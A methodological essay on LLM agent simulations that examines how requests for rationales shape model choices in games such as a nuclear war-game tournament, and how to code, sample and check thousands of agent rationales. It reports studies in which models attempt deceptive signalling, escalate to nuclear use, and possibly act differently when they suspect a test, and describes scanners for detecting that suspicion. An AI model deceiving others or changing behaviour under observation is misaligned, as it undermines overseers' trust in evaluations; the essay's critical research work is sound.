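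*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Every agent had to justify its decisions in words, so the study can't show what effect asking for reasons has. In its public goods game, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with 20 tokens per round, and each agent can join a group whose members pay to reward or punish one another. Four ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and OpenAI's reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6. The results for o3-mini also don't fit the paper's title well, because its average contribution rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 tokens (low) to 11.1 (medium) and 12.6 (high). The last figure comes from a single run, while the other two are averages of five.

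Later work weakens the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. *CoopEval* (2026) found that current models, with or without reasoning, mostly defect in social dilemmas unless some mechanism supports cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) concludes that reasoning models cooperate when cooperation is the best strategy. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperation pays best whatever the other player does, and models without reasoning did not. These studies also compare different models, but together they suggest that reasoning makes agents follow the payoffs more closely, which lowers cooperation in a one-shot dilemma and can raise it in other games.

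Asking for a rationale can change a model's choices even if the model already reasons, so researchers can't assume the request is harmless. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' choices between gambles when they were asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. For most models, the short explanation moved choices towards those of an idealised rational chooser, while the long one often moved them back. Four of the seven reasoning models hardly changed, but two shifted markedly when they had to give the mathematics.

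### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they ask people to talk through a task. They call it *reactivity*, which *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research* defines as a change in thinking caused by the method used to elicit it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the standard approach, distinguished between voicing thoughts as they occur and explaining them. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested the distinction in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies. According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found that people who only voiced their thoughts performed much as they would have in silence, while people who had to explain their thinking tended to perform better. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of medical diagnosis, suggests that talking might alter a person's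 reasoning by prompting new inferences and better strategies, or by competing with the task for attention.

Simulation prompts nearly always ask for explanations, the kind of request that changed people's performance in the human studies. Asking a model to "say what you are thinking" instead could still change its answer. A person can voice thoughts they are already having, but a model that would otherwise answer with a single letter has no running text to voice. Anything it writes before the answer adds computation, and each word affects the next. A reasoning trace is closer to thinking aloud, since the model generates it without being asked. The comparison with people is also limited because the human studies mostly measured performance on tasks, whereas a choice between cooperation and defection has no correct answer.

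### What the prompts supplied in the nuclear tournament

The agents gave the assessments of rivals that Payne calls "unprompted" in answer to questions in the reflection phase. Those questions also cover theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe) and metacognition (reasoning about one's own thinking), both of which his abstract says the models demonstrate. The agent has to judge the opponent's credibility. It also has to assess its own skill at forecasting, judging honesty and reasoning about its own reasoning, and then assess the opponent on similar points.

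Many of the paper's most striking quotations are answers to these questions, including Claude's verdict that GPT-5.2 had "poor self-awareness of their own credibility erosion" and GPT-5.2's remark that it could calibrate its uncertainty but hadn't turned this into better predictions. Payne also counts references to credibility, which average 9.2 per game for Claude and 4.1 for GPT-5.2. Because the engine prompted the models about credibility every turn, the count can be evidence of spontaneous interest only if it excludes answers to that prompt, and Payne doesn't say whether it does.

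The consistency statement had an even more specific template. An agent that acted at or above the level it predicted for its opponent had to explain why it accepted the risk, while one that acted below that level had to argue that restraint was optimal given the territory, the military balance and the risk of miscalculation. Restraint therefore required a longer defence, which may have pushed agents towards escalation, although Payne didn't test this.

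The template also affects how to read two of Claude's statements. Payne contrasts GPT-5.2's caution with Claude's "I am willing to accept the high risk of escalation", but these words closely follow the instruction. He also treats Claude's statement that it was escalating above its "predicted opponent action" as an admission of deceptive signalling. But the quoted words compare Claude's action with its forecast, as the template required, and don't mention its signal.

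The rules and scenarios invited other reported behavior without asking for it directly. According to the abstract, the models "spontaneously attempt deception", but the game had them send a public signal and choose a private action, and allowed the two to differ. Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, but the profile of State Beta's leader had already called him unpredictable and his decision style "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated.

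The evidence is weaker still for power transition theory, which holds that wars become more likely when a rising state challenges a declining one. Payne finds strong support for it in declining powers that fear for their global credibility and rising powers that seize their moment. But the declining power had read in the scenario that backing down would trigger "a cascade of challenges globally", and the rising power had read that this was its moment. Claude cited the scenario as its source for the claim that the opportunity might not come again. That claim isn't in the scenario texts Payne prints, so the prompts probably contained more than the paper shows.

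Explicit encouragement in the scenario text may explain some of the apparent weakness of the nuclear taboo, but not all of it. Agents in one scenario read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and agents in another read that, with the regime's survival at stake, they had to consider all options. All three strategic nuclear wars occurred in these two scenarios. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in the race for minerals, where the scenario text mentions a deadline but not nuclear weapons.

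Some of what the agents wrote goes beyond both the questions and the rules:

- In the scenario that urged a first strike, Claude objected that its intelligence was only of moderate confidence, and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. The confidence rating came from its briefing, but the scenario pressed for the opposite conclusion.
- GPT-5.2 wrote that its nuclear strikes would avoid population centres. The option it chose mentions tactical strikes but doesn't mention sparing cities.
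- Claude noted that an accident its opponent took for a choice could serve as cover for a deliberate escalation. The rules made the accident private, but no question asked how to exploit it.

The models also differed from one another, even though all three played both leaders. Payne codes unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of Gemini's turns, 14% of Claude's and none of GPT-5.2's. He rightly argues from such differences that the historical framing didn't determine behaviour. But the comparison can't rule out that the framing pushed all three models in the same direction, because no model played without it.

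There are still good reasons to ask structured questions. If every agent answers the same questions each turn, a researcher can compare models and follow one model's view of its rival through a game. When an agent answering an open question doesn't mention credibility, it may have ignored credibility or only left it out of the answer. A recorded forecast is also more useful than a vague remark about the opponent because the researcher can check whether it was right. Payne's request ensured that the models would make predictions, but it didn't determine the size of their errors, which averaged 85 points for Claude and 149 for Gemini. The questions explain why a topic appears, but the researcher can still study what each model said about it and whether it was right.

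### When agents reread their own reasons

Payne's engine feeds each phase's text into the next, so if an agent misjudges its opponent in the reflection, the forecast and the decision both start from that mistake. The forecast may also affect play by itself, because it resembles a known method for changing decisions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, Social Chain-of-Thought, in which a model predicts its opponent's move before choosing its own. Researchers introduced it to help models act on their predictions.

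Agents' stated reasons can also affect their decisions in later turns. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed each agent its own decisions, reasoning and results from the previous five rounds. At the low and medium reasoning settings, o3-mini kept its contributions almost fixed. Rereading five justifications for the same contribution could encourage the model to repeat it, but the model might have been just as rigid without them. The study has no condition that separates these explanations.

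*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that the content of an agent's memory matters. The researchers ran seven models through four repeated games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The agents saw past moves but not the reasons for them. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. Replacing the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, so length alone didn't cause the decline.

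When Liu and colleagues removed the instruction to reason, the decline was often smaller. The effect of asking for reasons can therefore depend on what else the prompt contains. An agent that has to reason about a long record of betrayals has more grounds for distrust. Old rationales full of suspicion might have the same effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

They also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on reasoning that emphasised long-term benefits. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. This is evidence that a style of reasoning can change actions, but 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning.

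### Control arms and what they cost

A researcher can measure these effects by running extra versions of the simulation, called *control arms*, that each change one feature of the request for reasons.

| Control arm | What it measures against the original | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale: the agent replies with an action only | The whole effect of the request on actions | No prompted text to study |
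| Rationale after the action | The effect of writing reasons first | The text can only justify a finished choice |
| Neutral wording: "Write down what matters to your decision" | How much content the specific questions supply | Answers are harder to compare, and silence is ambiguous |
| No feedback: the agent sees past moves but not its past reasons | The effect of rereading | The agent may lose plans that span several turns |

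*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on a two-player guessing game, has usable wording for two of these. Under the prompt with reasoning off, the model must give only the letter of its choice. Under the prompt with reasoning on, it must think step by step and end with a fixed sentence. The history text in the prompt lists the model's previous choices without any reasons, as an arm without feedback requires.

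Reasoning models complicate the first two arms because they may still reason in the trace. The researcher has to switch the trace off, which not every provider allows, or accept that the arm removes only the prompted text. In the arm with the rationale after the action, the engine must keep each rationale out of the next turn's prompt, or it will precede the next action. The neutral request should produce about as much text as the original, since the amount of explanation can affect choices too. It should also not specify a tone, because a prompt that forbids hedging, as in the poker experiment discussed later, makes a model's confident prose hard to interpret.

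*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these formats in a survey about affordable housing. Three models answered matched questions with a choice only, a choice followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice. When the explanation came first, the choice differed from the choice-only answer in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons. Some of that difference is chance, because a model can give different answers to identical prompts. Any such experiment should run the choice-only format twice to measure how often this happens, which this one did not do.

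Running enough games is the largest expense. Adding all four arms to Payne's tournament would raise it from 21 games to 105, and 21 games per arm would still reveal only very large effects. A researcher needs nearly 400 independent games per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% in how often an event occurs, at the usual 5% significance level. A drop as large as GPT-4o's in the public goods game would show up in a few dozen trials.

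Replaying a single saved turn under each arm, as Duffy and colleagues did for Diplomacy, takes less compute than running full games. This would suit Payne's study well, because his claim about unprompted assessments concerns what the models write on a given turn. A few hundred replays with neutral wording would test it. Replays can't measure effects that build up over a game, such as an agent's growing tendency to stick to a plan it keeps rereading, so those require full runs.

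## Sorting rationales into categories, and checking the coders

A few hundred replays of one turn would yield a few hundred paragraphs, and someone would still have to decide in which of them the agent assesses the opponent's credibility. Researchers call this work *coding*. A *code* is a category assigned to a text, such as "perceived threat", and a *codebook* is the set of written rules for assigning codes. A *coder*, either a person or a language model, applies the rules. Researchers can then count the texts under each code, but any text the coder misreads may be counted under the wrong one.

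### From a sample to a codebook

A researcher first reads a random sample of rationales that covers every model, every scenario and both early and late turns, and notes which reasons recur. Deriving categories from the texts in this way is called *open coding*. In *deductive coding*, the researcher takes the categories from a theory or an earlier study. Many projects need both. For example, a specialist in deterrence will look for credibility from the start, but may discover only by reading the rationales that agents also cite their own past mistakes.

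Each code then needs a definition. "Fear" is too loose for Varn's rationales, because one coder will look for emotional language and another for any mention of Osk's army. A usable entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Perceived threat (invented) |
|---|---|
| Definition | The agent gives a possible hostile act by another state as a reason for its own action |
| Counts | "Osk's exercises may hide an attack. Two brigades at the river would make a crossing costly." |
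| Doesn't count | "Osk has 40,000 troops near the river." |
| Borderline, counts | "Osk will be strong enough to invade next year, so we must move now." |
| Borderline, doesn't count | "Their exercises give me a pretext." The agent treats the exercises as an excuse, not a danger |

Borderline cases matter most, since coders seldom disagree about the obvious ones. The codebook must also specify how much text gets a single set of codes. A prisoner's dilemma rationale is a short paragraph, so one set is enough. In Payne's nuclear tournament, an agent's text for a single turn is so long that almost every code would apply somewhere in it. Coding each phase or paragraph separately would be more informative.

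In the pilot, two coders separately apply the draft to perhaps 100 new rationales and trace each disagreement to its cause. Some disagreements are slips, but others occur because a definition has two reasonable readings. The researcher rewrites any such definition and pilots it again on fresh texts, because a rule will look better than it is if tested on the texts used to write it. *AI-Assisted Qualitative Coding*, a practical guide from Innovations for Poverty Action, similarly advises that if two models used as coders often disagree, the definitions are probably too vague. *CAT* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) provides a template for a manual for coding chat messages from economic experiments, along with software that applies the manual.

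Adding rules for borderline cases makes a codebook longer, which may make coders less accurate. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had pairs of model coders label texts from education, law, sociology and medicine, and found that accuracy was higher with shorter codebooks. But their review of earlier work includes a case where rules drawn from debates over borderline cases improved accuracy. A sensible compromise is to have few codes and write rules only for confusions that came up in the pilot. Kim and Mitchell also let their coders answer "undecidable", which keeps forced guesses from being recorded as judgements.

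Once the pilot goes well, the researcher stops changing the rules and the coders work through the full set. Finally, to validate the codes, people code a random portion without seeing the existing codes, and the researcher compares the results.

### Keywords, people and models

The easiest way to code rationales is to search them for keywords. This is fast and gives the same result every time, but a search for "attack" matches both "Osk may attack" and "I will attack", and it misses a rationale that describes an invasion in other words. It also counts words the agent copied from its prompt.

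This last problem affects a study that combined human open coding with keyword counts. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-ABCBench, 30 tests of whether simulated people respond to security and privacy questions as real people did in 15 earlier studies. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100. To find out why some set-ups did better, the researchers randomly sampled rationales from set-ups that scored 80 or more and from set-ups that scored below 50. Two team members read the sample, picked out typical patterns of reasoning and agreed on key terms that indicated them. The team then counted those terms across all the agents in selected set-ups. They report no measure of how often the two readers agreed before discussion.

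Some of the counts changed a lot when Li and colleagues added a passage to the prompt about how ordinary people weigh everyday trade-offs. In a test about disclosing sensitive information, the word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 rationales without the passage and 61 of 100 with it. In a survey of attitudes to security, "convenience" went from 2 of 209 responses to 75. They conclude that the agents had moved from blanket rules to weighing drawbacks against benefits. But the passage contains "benefit" twice and "convenience" once, so the agents may partly have been repeating it. The passage did change more than vocabulary. One agent that had called itself extremely motivated to protect its accounts (5 out of 5) answered 3 with the passage, and wrote that it balanced security with convenience. To separate reasoning from repetition, the researchers could reword the passage without the two terms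 and have people code whether the agents still weigh gains against drawbacks.

Another of their counts is less vulnerable to this problem. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 125 of 759 agents with one kind of character description mentioned practical obstacles, such as not owning a shredder. With a description written specifically for the survey, only one of 759 did. However, 754 of the agents in this second group had given the most protective answer, and an agent that claims always to shred its documents has no obstacle to explain, so the count mostly repeats information already in the answers. Li and colleagues caution against treating these findings as definitive explanations of what the agents did.

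People can recognise an idea in unfamiliar words, but they are slow. At half a minute per text, one person would need about 266 hours to code the 31,949 rationales that Payne and Alloui-Cros collected. People also make mistakes. For example, Payne and Alloui-Cros describe OpenAI's model in one rationale as reflecting on the time horizon "before deciding to defect", but the printed text ends with a decision to cooperate.

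A model coder can recognize paraphrases as a person does, at closer to the speed of a text search. But it will answer even a vague question, and two models may interpret that question differently, as happened in the prisoner's dilemma study.

### Measuring agreement

Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random 10% of their rationales, 3,194 texts, and had two models code them separately. The coders were a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, although the paper misprints both names. They answered two questions about each rationale:

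- Does it refer to the remaining rounds or the chance that the match will end? (Explicit, implicit or none.)
- Does it state a hypothesis about what type of player the opponent is? (Yes or no.)

The paper calls these *horizon awareness* and *opponent modelling*. The coders agreed in 84.01% of cases on horizon awareness and 86.6% on opponent modelling. Raw agreement includes agreement by chance, so the higher figure doesn't show that opponent modelling is the more reliable code. For example, two coders who said "yes" to nearly every rationale without reading it would agree nearly all the time.

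*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. To find *p*ₑ, the researcher assumes that each coder answers at random but keeps their usual proportion of each answer. Suppose both coders say "yes" 75% of the time. By chance, both would say "yes" to 56.25% of the texts (0.75 × 0.75) and "no" to 6.25% (0.25 × 0.25), so they would agree on 62.5%. With raw agreement of 86.6%, kappa is (0.866 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.64.

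If both coders instead say "yes" 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same raw agreement of 86.6% gives a kappa of only about 0.26. Nearly all of the agreement could then be due to chance. A raw percentage means little unless the researcher also reports how often each coder used each code.

Payne and Alloui-Cros give separate kappas in an appendix:

| Question | Possible answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
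|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon awareness | 3 | 84.01% | 0.7548 |
| Opponent modelling | 2 | 86.60% | 0.6029 |

Kappa reverses the order because it corrects for matches expected by chance, which are more common on a yes-or-no question where "yes" is common than on a question with three answers in regular use. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 66% for opponent modelling and 35% for horizon awareness.

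The methods section of the paper gives only one kappa, 0.79, and calls it substantial agreement. That value is higher than both figures in the appendix, so it can't be their average, and the paper doesn't explain where it came from. A reader who sees only the methods section will overestimate the reliability of the opponent-modelling code, which has a kappa of 0.60. Verbal labels are also inconsistent near this value, since the appendix calls 0.6029 "moderate" while other researchers call anything above 0.6 "substantial".

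### Why the coders split on opponent modelling

Payne and Alloui-Cros examined a sample of the 424 disputed cases and found that the two coders had applied different thresholds. The Gemini coder marked "yes" only for rationales that proposed a strategy or type for the opponent, such as Tit for Tat. The Claude coder also accepted any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves, such as "since they have cooperated, I will".

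The published totals show how one-sided the disputes were. The Gemini coder said "yes" to 73.0% of the rationales and the Claude coder to 85.5%. Together with the raw agreement, these rates fix all four combinations of answers, shown here to the nearest half point:

| | Claude coder: yes | Claude coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini coder: yes | 72.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini coder: no | 13% | 14% |

In about 97% of the disagreements, the Claude coder marked "yes" and the Gemini coder marked "no". Careless errors would have been split more evenly between the two directions. The Claude coder also marked "yes" for nearly half of the rationales that the Gemini coder marked "no", so the study doesn't establish what a rationale without opponent modelling looks like.

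Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute the split to ambiguity in what it means to model an opponent. The ambiguity is real, but their definition requires a hypothesis about the opponent's type, which favours the strict reading. This matters because they treat the code as evidence of theory of mind, and the code loses much of its meaning under the lenient reading. Tit for Tat contains no model of its opponent, yet if someone wrote its rule out as a rationale ("they cooperated, so I will cooperate"), the Claude coder would count it as opponent modelling.

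A pilot would probably have exposed the problem within the first hundred texts, and one borderline example in the codebook could have settled it. The broad finding doesn't depend on the coders' disagreement, since even the strict coder saw opponent modelling in nearly three quarters of the rationales. Smaller comparisons are less secure. For example, the paper reports that Gemini modelled its opponent in 78.5% of rationales after the opponent cooperated and 70.2% after it defected. If the coders disagreed more often about rationales that followed one of these moves, a stricter or more lenient rule could widen or remove that gap.

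### Two figures for the same code

The horizon code has a different problem. In one passage, Payne and Alloui-Cros report that Gemini thinks about time in 94% of its rationales and OpenAI's model in 76%. These figures come from a table that gives Gemini 52.9% explicit and 42.0% implicit references, or 94.9% together. Another table breaks horizon awareness down by type of tournament:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini | OpenAI |
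|---|---|---|
| 10% | 696 of 1,077 | 380 of 652 |
| 25% | 120 of 218 | 55 of 129 |
| 75% | 146 of 148 | 3 of 10 |
| 10%, with a random player reintroduced each phase | 213 of 235 | 120 of 179 |
| Total | 1,175 of 1,678 (70.0%) | 558 of 970 (57.5%) |

The totals are far below 94% and 76%, although the paper describes both tables as based on codes that the two coders agreed on.

Leaving disputed cases out of one table and counting them as "no" in the other would not explain the difference between the tables. The coders would have to have disagreed on about 26% of Gemini's rationales to turn 94.9% into 70.0%, and on about 25% of OpenAI's to explain the other pair of figures. Overall agreement could then be at most 79%, even if they agreed on all the remaining rationales, but the paper reports 84%.

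The coders' totals suggest that the higher figures are the wrong ones. The Gemini coder found a reference to time in 78.3% of the sampled rationales and the Claude coder in 75.7%. If the players' rates were 94.9% for Gemini, 76.4% for OpenAI and 100% for Claude (which played in one tournament), about 90% of the whole sample would mention time, more than either coder found. Excluding the rationales the coders disagreed on can't explain the difference. The coders answered "none" for 21.7% and 24.3% of the texts and disagreed on only 16%, so they must have agreed on "none" for at least 15% of the sample, which means that at most 82% of the agreed cases could mention time. The lower figures imply about 71% for the whole sample, just below both coders' totals, as expected for a count of rationales where both coders saw a reference.

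The paper may combine several rounds of coding. Its tables on opponent modelling include 314 OpenAI rationales from the 25% tournaments, whereas the table above has 129. An appendix describes the coded file as a "hand-coded" sample of more than 5,000 rationales, but the methods section reports 3,194 texts and two model coders. Different rounds could also explain the unexplained kappa of 0.79. A recount of the released data could show whether this is right.

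Until then, 70% is the safer figure for Gemini. Gemini mentions time more often than OpenAI's model in both sets of figures, so the paper's comparison between the two still holds. Neither set measures how often the models would bring up the future unprompted, because every prompt stated the chance that the match would end.

### How model coders compare with people

The agreement between Gemini and Claude shows only how similarly the two models read the texts. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare model coders with human ones, and the models generally do well, though not in every category.

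Hila and Hauser (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*, had ChatGPT sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into 21 policy areas, using an established codebook. Their best prompting method, which broke the task into steps, reached 77.5% accuracy and a kappa of 0.744. Kappa is close to the accuracy here because coders seldom agree by chance when there are 21 categories. The kappa is respectable, but the model still put more than one in five cases in the wrong category.

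Broad categories appear to be harder for models to code. Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025), in *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared two OpenAI models with manual coding of transcripts in physics education. After they tuned the prompts and settings, kappa was above 0.6 for three themes but only moderate for a fourth, and they report that the models were limited in rating concepts not specific to physics. Many codes that interest simulation researchers, such as trust or caution, are similarly general.

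Messages between participants in economic experiments are closer to agents' rationales, because the writers are explaining or negotiating moves in a game. Çelebi and Penczynski (2025) tested whether instructions written for human coders could serve as prompts with moderate changes, using texts about promises and strategic thinking from four experiments. *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) describes the agreement in that study as good.

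In a more demanding test, Baranski and his co-authors had three research assistants and three models recode messages from three published experiments, all using the same instructions. Each model coded every message five times, and the researchers took the most common answer. Average kappa was 0.750 between the models and the new assistants, compared with 0.682 between the new assistants and the original human coding. By this measure, replacing people with models changed the codes no more than replacing one team of people with another. The comparison may favor the models somewhat, because they worked from the same materials as the new assistants, while the original teams had used various methods.

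The researchers also checked whether the model's codes led to the same conclusions as the human coders' codes, since coders can agree on most texts and still differ on the few that determine a result. Across the three experiments, the main conclusions held, although some statistical details changed. In one of the original experiments, for example, players reached the efficient outcome more often when a message contained a promise, and this result held whether people or models identified the promises.

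The models' errors were often systematic. Groups of players had invented shorthand for common ideas, which the research assistants understood and the models misread. Explaining the terms in the prompt largely fixed this, but the researchers knew which terms to explain only because people had coded the same messages. Baranski and colleagues therefore recommend that research assistants always code some of the data, even though model coding cost less than a fifth as much.

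None of these studies used a model to code rationales written by other models. Such rationales tend to be fluent and explicit, which may make them easier to code than hurried chat. But they often repeat the language of strategy textbooks, and a model coder may credit a rationale with strategic reasoning only because it uses those terms.

### When two models agree and are both wrong

Suppose two coders each classify 90% of texts correctly on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the texts and are both wrong on only 1%. If they make the same errors, they agree on every text and are both wrong on 10%. The second pair has a perfect kappa, but its coders are no more accurate than the first pair, and comparing their labels will never reveal a mistake.

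Language models are likely to share errors because companies train them on overlapping text, and the coders in a study usually work from the same codebook, with the same gaps. Baranski and colleagues found that adding more models only modestly improved agreement with people, which they attribute to shared biases. Running the same model repeatedly helped even less, since its answers hardly changed. Letting the coders discuss their differences isn't clearly a remedy either. In Kim and Mitchell's experiments, accuracy was higher where the two model coders argued intensely and failed to settle the dispute, so consensus between models may not indicate a correct answer.

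Using a coder from a model family that isn't playing removes one source of bias, since a model may read its own characteristic phrases more generously than another model's. In the prisoner's dilemma study, Claude 3 Haiku coded rationales from a tournament in which it was also a player, and a Gemini model coded Gemini's. Nothing in the paper shows that this biased the coding, but the design can't rule it out. The study also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sum up each player's character. It described the Gemini player as a "calculating game theorist" and OpenAI's as an idealist. These descriptions are suggestive, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had no codebook, no second coder checked its work, and it belonged to the same family as one of the players.

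Coders should also work without knowing which action the agent took. A coder that sees that Varn attacked may read an ambiguous remark about the river as aggressive. Aggressive reasons would then correlate with attacks partly because the coder used the attacks to identify the reasons. This risk applies to Payne and Alloui-Cros, who compare their codes with cooperation rates. Deleting the action from the coder's input isn't enough, because many of the rationales in their study end with a sentence such as "Therefore, I will choose to defect." The researcher also has to mask those sentences, then check that the masking hasn't removed any reasons.

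Some codes, such as factual error, require more context than the rationale itself. In one match, OpenAI's model cooperated on the grounds that both players had "consistently cooperated", although the opponent had just defected. A coder who saw only the rationale would not catch the error. The coder needs the history of moves up to that turn, but still not the move that followed.

Finally, the coder's version has to stay fixed. The identifier that Payne and Alloui-Cros give for their Gemini coder ends in "latest" and has no date. If the provider changes the model behind it during the coding, a change in the coder can look like a change in the agents. Using a dated version or a downloaded model avoids this. Researchers who have to switch coders can have the new one recode a few hundred of the old texts and compare its codes with the originals.

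These precautions reduce particular errors, but only a comparison with human coders can show how many remain. A sample of 200 rationales is large enough to be useful, and two people can each code it in under two hours at half a minute per text. If the model matches their agreed answer 85% of the time, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. However, a random sample will contain few rare answers. In the prisoner's dilemma sample, both models coded opponent modelling as "no" in only 14% of cases, so a random 200 would include about 28 of them. Drawing extra texts from that group gives a better chance of finding rationales that both models misread, provided that later estimates correct for the uneven sampling.

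## Reading thousands of rationales across turns and runs

Two people can code a sample of 200 rationales in an afternoon, but a whole corpus takes far longer. Payne's corpus has 780,000 words from only 21 games. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, one person would need about 54 hours to read it once, without stopping to assign codes or check what happened on the previous turn.

### How the text grows, and what a model costs

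The volume of text is a product of five numbers:

words = agents × turns × runs per condition × conditions × words per rationale

A researcher who compares three versions of the prompt for Varn and Osk, with 50 seeds of each and 20 turns per run, will record 6,000 decisions. If each agent writes as much as Payne's did, they will produce about 7.1 million words, which would take twelve working weeks to read. Rivera and colleagues set a 250-word limit, which still allowed 4.2 million words over their 150 runs. The number of messages can grow faster than the number of rationales as agents are added, because two agents have two one-way channels between them and eight agents have 56.

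Language models read much faster, and they are cheap for a simulation of this size. Providers charge by the *token*, which averages about three quarters of an English word. *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, by the training company Enterprise DNA, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Payne's corpus is a little over a million tokens, so it costs about $5 to read. Sending a 2,000-token codebook with each of the 658 decisions adds $7, and 658 answers of 100 tokens add $2, bringing the total to about $14. If the model also writes a 1,000-token reasoning trace before each answer, which providers usually bill as output, the total is about $33.

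When rationales are short, most of the cost can come from sending the codebook repeatedly. If the 31,949 rationales in the prisoner's dilemma study average 100 words, reading them costs about $21, while sending the same codebook with each one costs $319. Coding 20 rationales per request would cut the codebook cost sharply, but the model's judgement of one rationale could then affect its judgement of the next.

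Running the model costs little compared with the researcher's time. A person still has to check the model's work, and can read only a small fraction of the corpus.

### Which rationales people should read

In a *random sample*, every rationale has the same chance of selection, so the share of the sample with a given code is a fair estimate of the share in the whole log. A random sample can easily miss rare behaviour, though. Suppose a researcher reads 300 independently drawn rationales and finds no plan to deceive in any of them. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate of 1% is therefore still just about plausible, and in the prisoner's dilemma corpus it would mean about 320 unread rationales with such a plan. After *n* independent readings without a case, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes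 about 3,000 readings without a case.

To draw a *stratified sample*, the researcher divides the log into groups and samples from each. This ensures that small but important groups, such as the last turns before a deadline, get enough readings. The researcher then has to weight each group by its share of the log. Suppose final turns make up 10% of a log, and the researcher reads 150 rationales from final turns and 150 from earlier ones. Thirty of the final-turn rationales (20%) and three of the earlier ones (2%) threaten nuclear use. Pooling them gives 33 of 300, or 11%, which overstates the rate because final turns make up half the sample. The weighted estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%.

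*Targeted sampling* selects the texts most likely to contain the behaviour, for example by searching for "bluff" or "pretext". It is the fastest way to find out whether the behaviour occurs and to collect borderline cases for a codebook. Researchers can't use it to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, because they don't know how many cases use other words.

Quotations in papers are usually a targeted sample too, picked for interest. Payne illustrates the models' reasoning with lines such as "State Beta may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit." This establishes that a model wrote such a sentence at least once. A paper could fill much the same page with quotations whether passages like it occurred in 1% of the 658 decisions (six or seven) or in 60% (about 395). Giving the count beside the quotation shows how common such passages are, and drawing a few of the examples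 at random from the coded texts shows what an ordinary case looks like.

### Searching a log with a model

Several programs now combine targeted search with coding by a model, including Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs. Both were built mainly for tests of agents that write code or use a computer, but they can also process simulation logs converted to the right format.

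In Docent, the researcher describes a behaviour in ordinary words, such as "the agent cites a past betrayal as a reason for its move". Transluce's documentation explains how to refine this description into a detailed decision procedure that a model can apply, and how to record human judgements on particular runs. In the workflow described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model first reads each transcript separately and answers a question about it, and a later step sorts the answers into groups. An older feature let users search the log and cluster the results directly, but Transluce's *Search and clustering* now directs users to analysis plans instead.

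*Clustering* means grouping similar texts without fixing the categories in advance. A model given 200 rationales that cite a betrayal might group them under "broke a promise to withdraw", "attacked during talks" and "an accident that looked like an attack". The last group might never have occurred to the researcher, and it could become a code. But its size doesn't yet measure how common that reason is, because the model may draw the boundaries differently on another run, a rationale may fit two groups, and any rationale that the first step missed won't be in any group.

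In the example request in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the user tells the software to keep splitting clusters until each is specific enough to act on, and to accept edits to its reading plan automatically. Accepting edits without review may be fine for exploring, but a researcher who plans to publish a count should check the plan, because it contains the question the model actually answered.

Scout organises the work around *scanners*, each of which looks for one thing. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes several. One finds failed computer commands by matching a fixed text pattern, which needs no judgement. Another uses a model to judge whether an agent refused its task. It returns a category (none, partial or complete) and an explanation that cites particular messages, so a person can check the result in seconds. A third checks whether the agent suspected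 that it was being tested, and whether that suspicion appears only in its reasoning. This scanner would suit a war game, since an agent that thinks the war is a test may choose differently.

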